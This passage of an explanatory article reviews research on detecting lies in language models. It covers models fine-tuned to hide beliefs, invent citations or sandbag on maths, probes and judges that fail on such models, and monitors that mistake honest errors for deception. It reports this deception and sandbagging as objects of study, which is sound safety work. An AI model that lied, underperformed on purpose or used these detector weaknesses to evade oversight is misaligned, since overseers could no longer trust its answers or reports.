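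### Thirteen models trained to lie

For the second part, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. They used seven designs on each model, but one failed on the older model, leaving 13 trained models. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, but deny having any idea of the user's gender. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety, or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

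A model's reasoning might be learned from training examples and not reflect how it reaches its answers, so the researchers also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model has to choose between a masculine and a feminine verb form. On new tasks where gender mattered, the models built on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had learned 78% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.5 did so 60% of the time. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles for a hedge fund, the mathematics models reasoned about holding back. These results are evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call "use".

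The detectors then had to separate the models' denials from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
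|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Every method that doesn't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained models, although the Apollo probe's fall to 0.52 overstates its decline. Its AUROC was still 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set on ordinary responses, no longer separated the two. An auditor could perhaps set a better threshold for a single model, but would need known lies from that model to do so.

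A further experiment helps explain the drop. Instead of fine-tuning the model, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the original instructions about the user's gender. The Apollo probe also scored 0.50 on this model, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because the probe was trained on facts about the world and the lie is about what the model itself knows. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened the signal for that probe.

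The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, by far the best result. But the researchers had discarded every response whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief, so every remaining lie came with written evidence that the judge could use. The judge has much less evidence when a model doesn't write down its reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84.

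Cooney and colleagues distinguish two things people might want from lie detectors. The first is a useful warning sign to combine with other evidence, which these methods might provide. The second is a confident statement about belief, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has some hidden goal. They conclude that current methods are far from supporting such statements.

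### Verifying a belief to test a belief detector

To test whether a detector can identify lies, a researcher needs known lies. To know that a statement is a lie, the researcher must establish that the model believes the opposite, and a method that can do this is already a kind of lie detector. The test set can therefore include only lies that some other method has caught. This excludes lies from a model that never revealed its belief in its reasoning, its other answers or its behaviour, which is the sort of model that alignment researchers worry about most.

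The method used to verify lies also affects which detector looks best. If lies are verified using the model's written reasoning, a judge that reads that reasoning has an advantage. MASK uses neutral questions to verify what a model believes, so a detector that also asks neutral questions would have an advantage there. Cooney and colleagues suggest that making lies detectable by one method may make them easier to detect by others, but nobody has measured how much.

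If researchers don't verify what a model believes, they can't tell whether it is lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, but it might also have come to believe the new claim or have learned to produce the sentence automatically. In the last two cases it isn't lying, and a detector that correctly reports no lie is marked wrong. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For some families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. One team wrote that its models, which were trained to underperform deliberately, probably don't think of themselves as doing so. A detector could therefore score well on such models by detecting a trained habit, or score badly because there was no lie to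 detect.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

A model's own account of itself doesn't settle whether a false statement is an error or a lie either. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything, whether it had a hidden objective, and it said yes. On questions about four hidden traits it didn't have, it falsely confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. There is no reason to think the model believed these confessions were false, so they are closer to honest errors or guesses than to lies. Researchers who took them at face value would label the model's honest denials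 as lies.

### Reflexes and invented explanations

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight families of open models. They put the models in situations that encourage lying rather than training them to lie. As in MASK, they first recorded an answer under neutral conditions, then looked for a contradictory answer under pressure. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates and changed about a quarter of the labels.

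Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether the model had just lied, instead of fitting a probe, so that the detector could use everything the model computes. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability did transfer to another, where a model plays chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the type of lie did. The limited capacity of linear probes therefore can't fully explain why lie detectors generalise badly.

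The detectors may have failed partly because some of the responses labelled as lies weren't lies. In one setting, examples in the prompt teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The model picks a starred option that is wrong, then justifies it from the content of the question without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that produces the explanation may have no access to the process that produced the choice. The model would then be inventing a reason it has no grounds to doubt, as people sometimes do, so there would be no concealed belief for a detector to find.

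Sycophancy raises a similar question. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's preferred answer as a lie and tried to rule out that the model had been persuaded. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding the user's opinion can also change an answer at random, in either direction, so a method that counts every change towards the user as sycophantic will include these random changes. For one form of sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when it seems to be the model's own, GPT-5 changed 46% of the labels. A model with little confidence may also switch automatically to the user's answer, without representing that answer as false.

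Looking for deception among a model's internal features runs into these difficulties too. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that sparse-autoencoder features labeled "deception" failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. An automatic process wrote the labels from the text that activated each feature, so they may describe text about deception rather than deception by the model. The paper also notes that lying may arise from many features together. In a separate test on insider trading, some features distinguished models that made the illegal trade from those that refused, but this difference in behavior needn't reflect a difference in honesty.

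### Wrong on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a clear case of the difficulty of telling lies from honest errors, because a model that hides its ability and a model that lacks it both give wrong answers. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector trained on numerical summaries of honest and deceptive text. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing, and could even distinguish between two models that were both honest.

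A trusted language model used as a monitor had a related problem. It rated wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, with an absolute correlation of 0.66. That would work in a test where every wrong answer is deliberate, but in ordinary use the monitor would flag honest mistakes as deception. These detectors read text instead of activations, but a probe trained on the same examples could learn the same shortcuts. To rule them out, the honest examples have to include wrong answers that the same model gave while trying to answer correctly.
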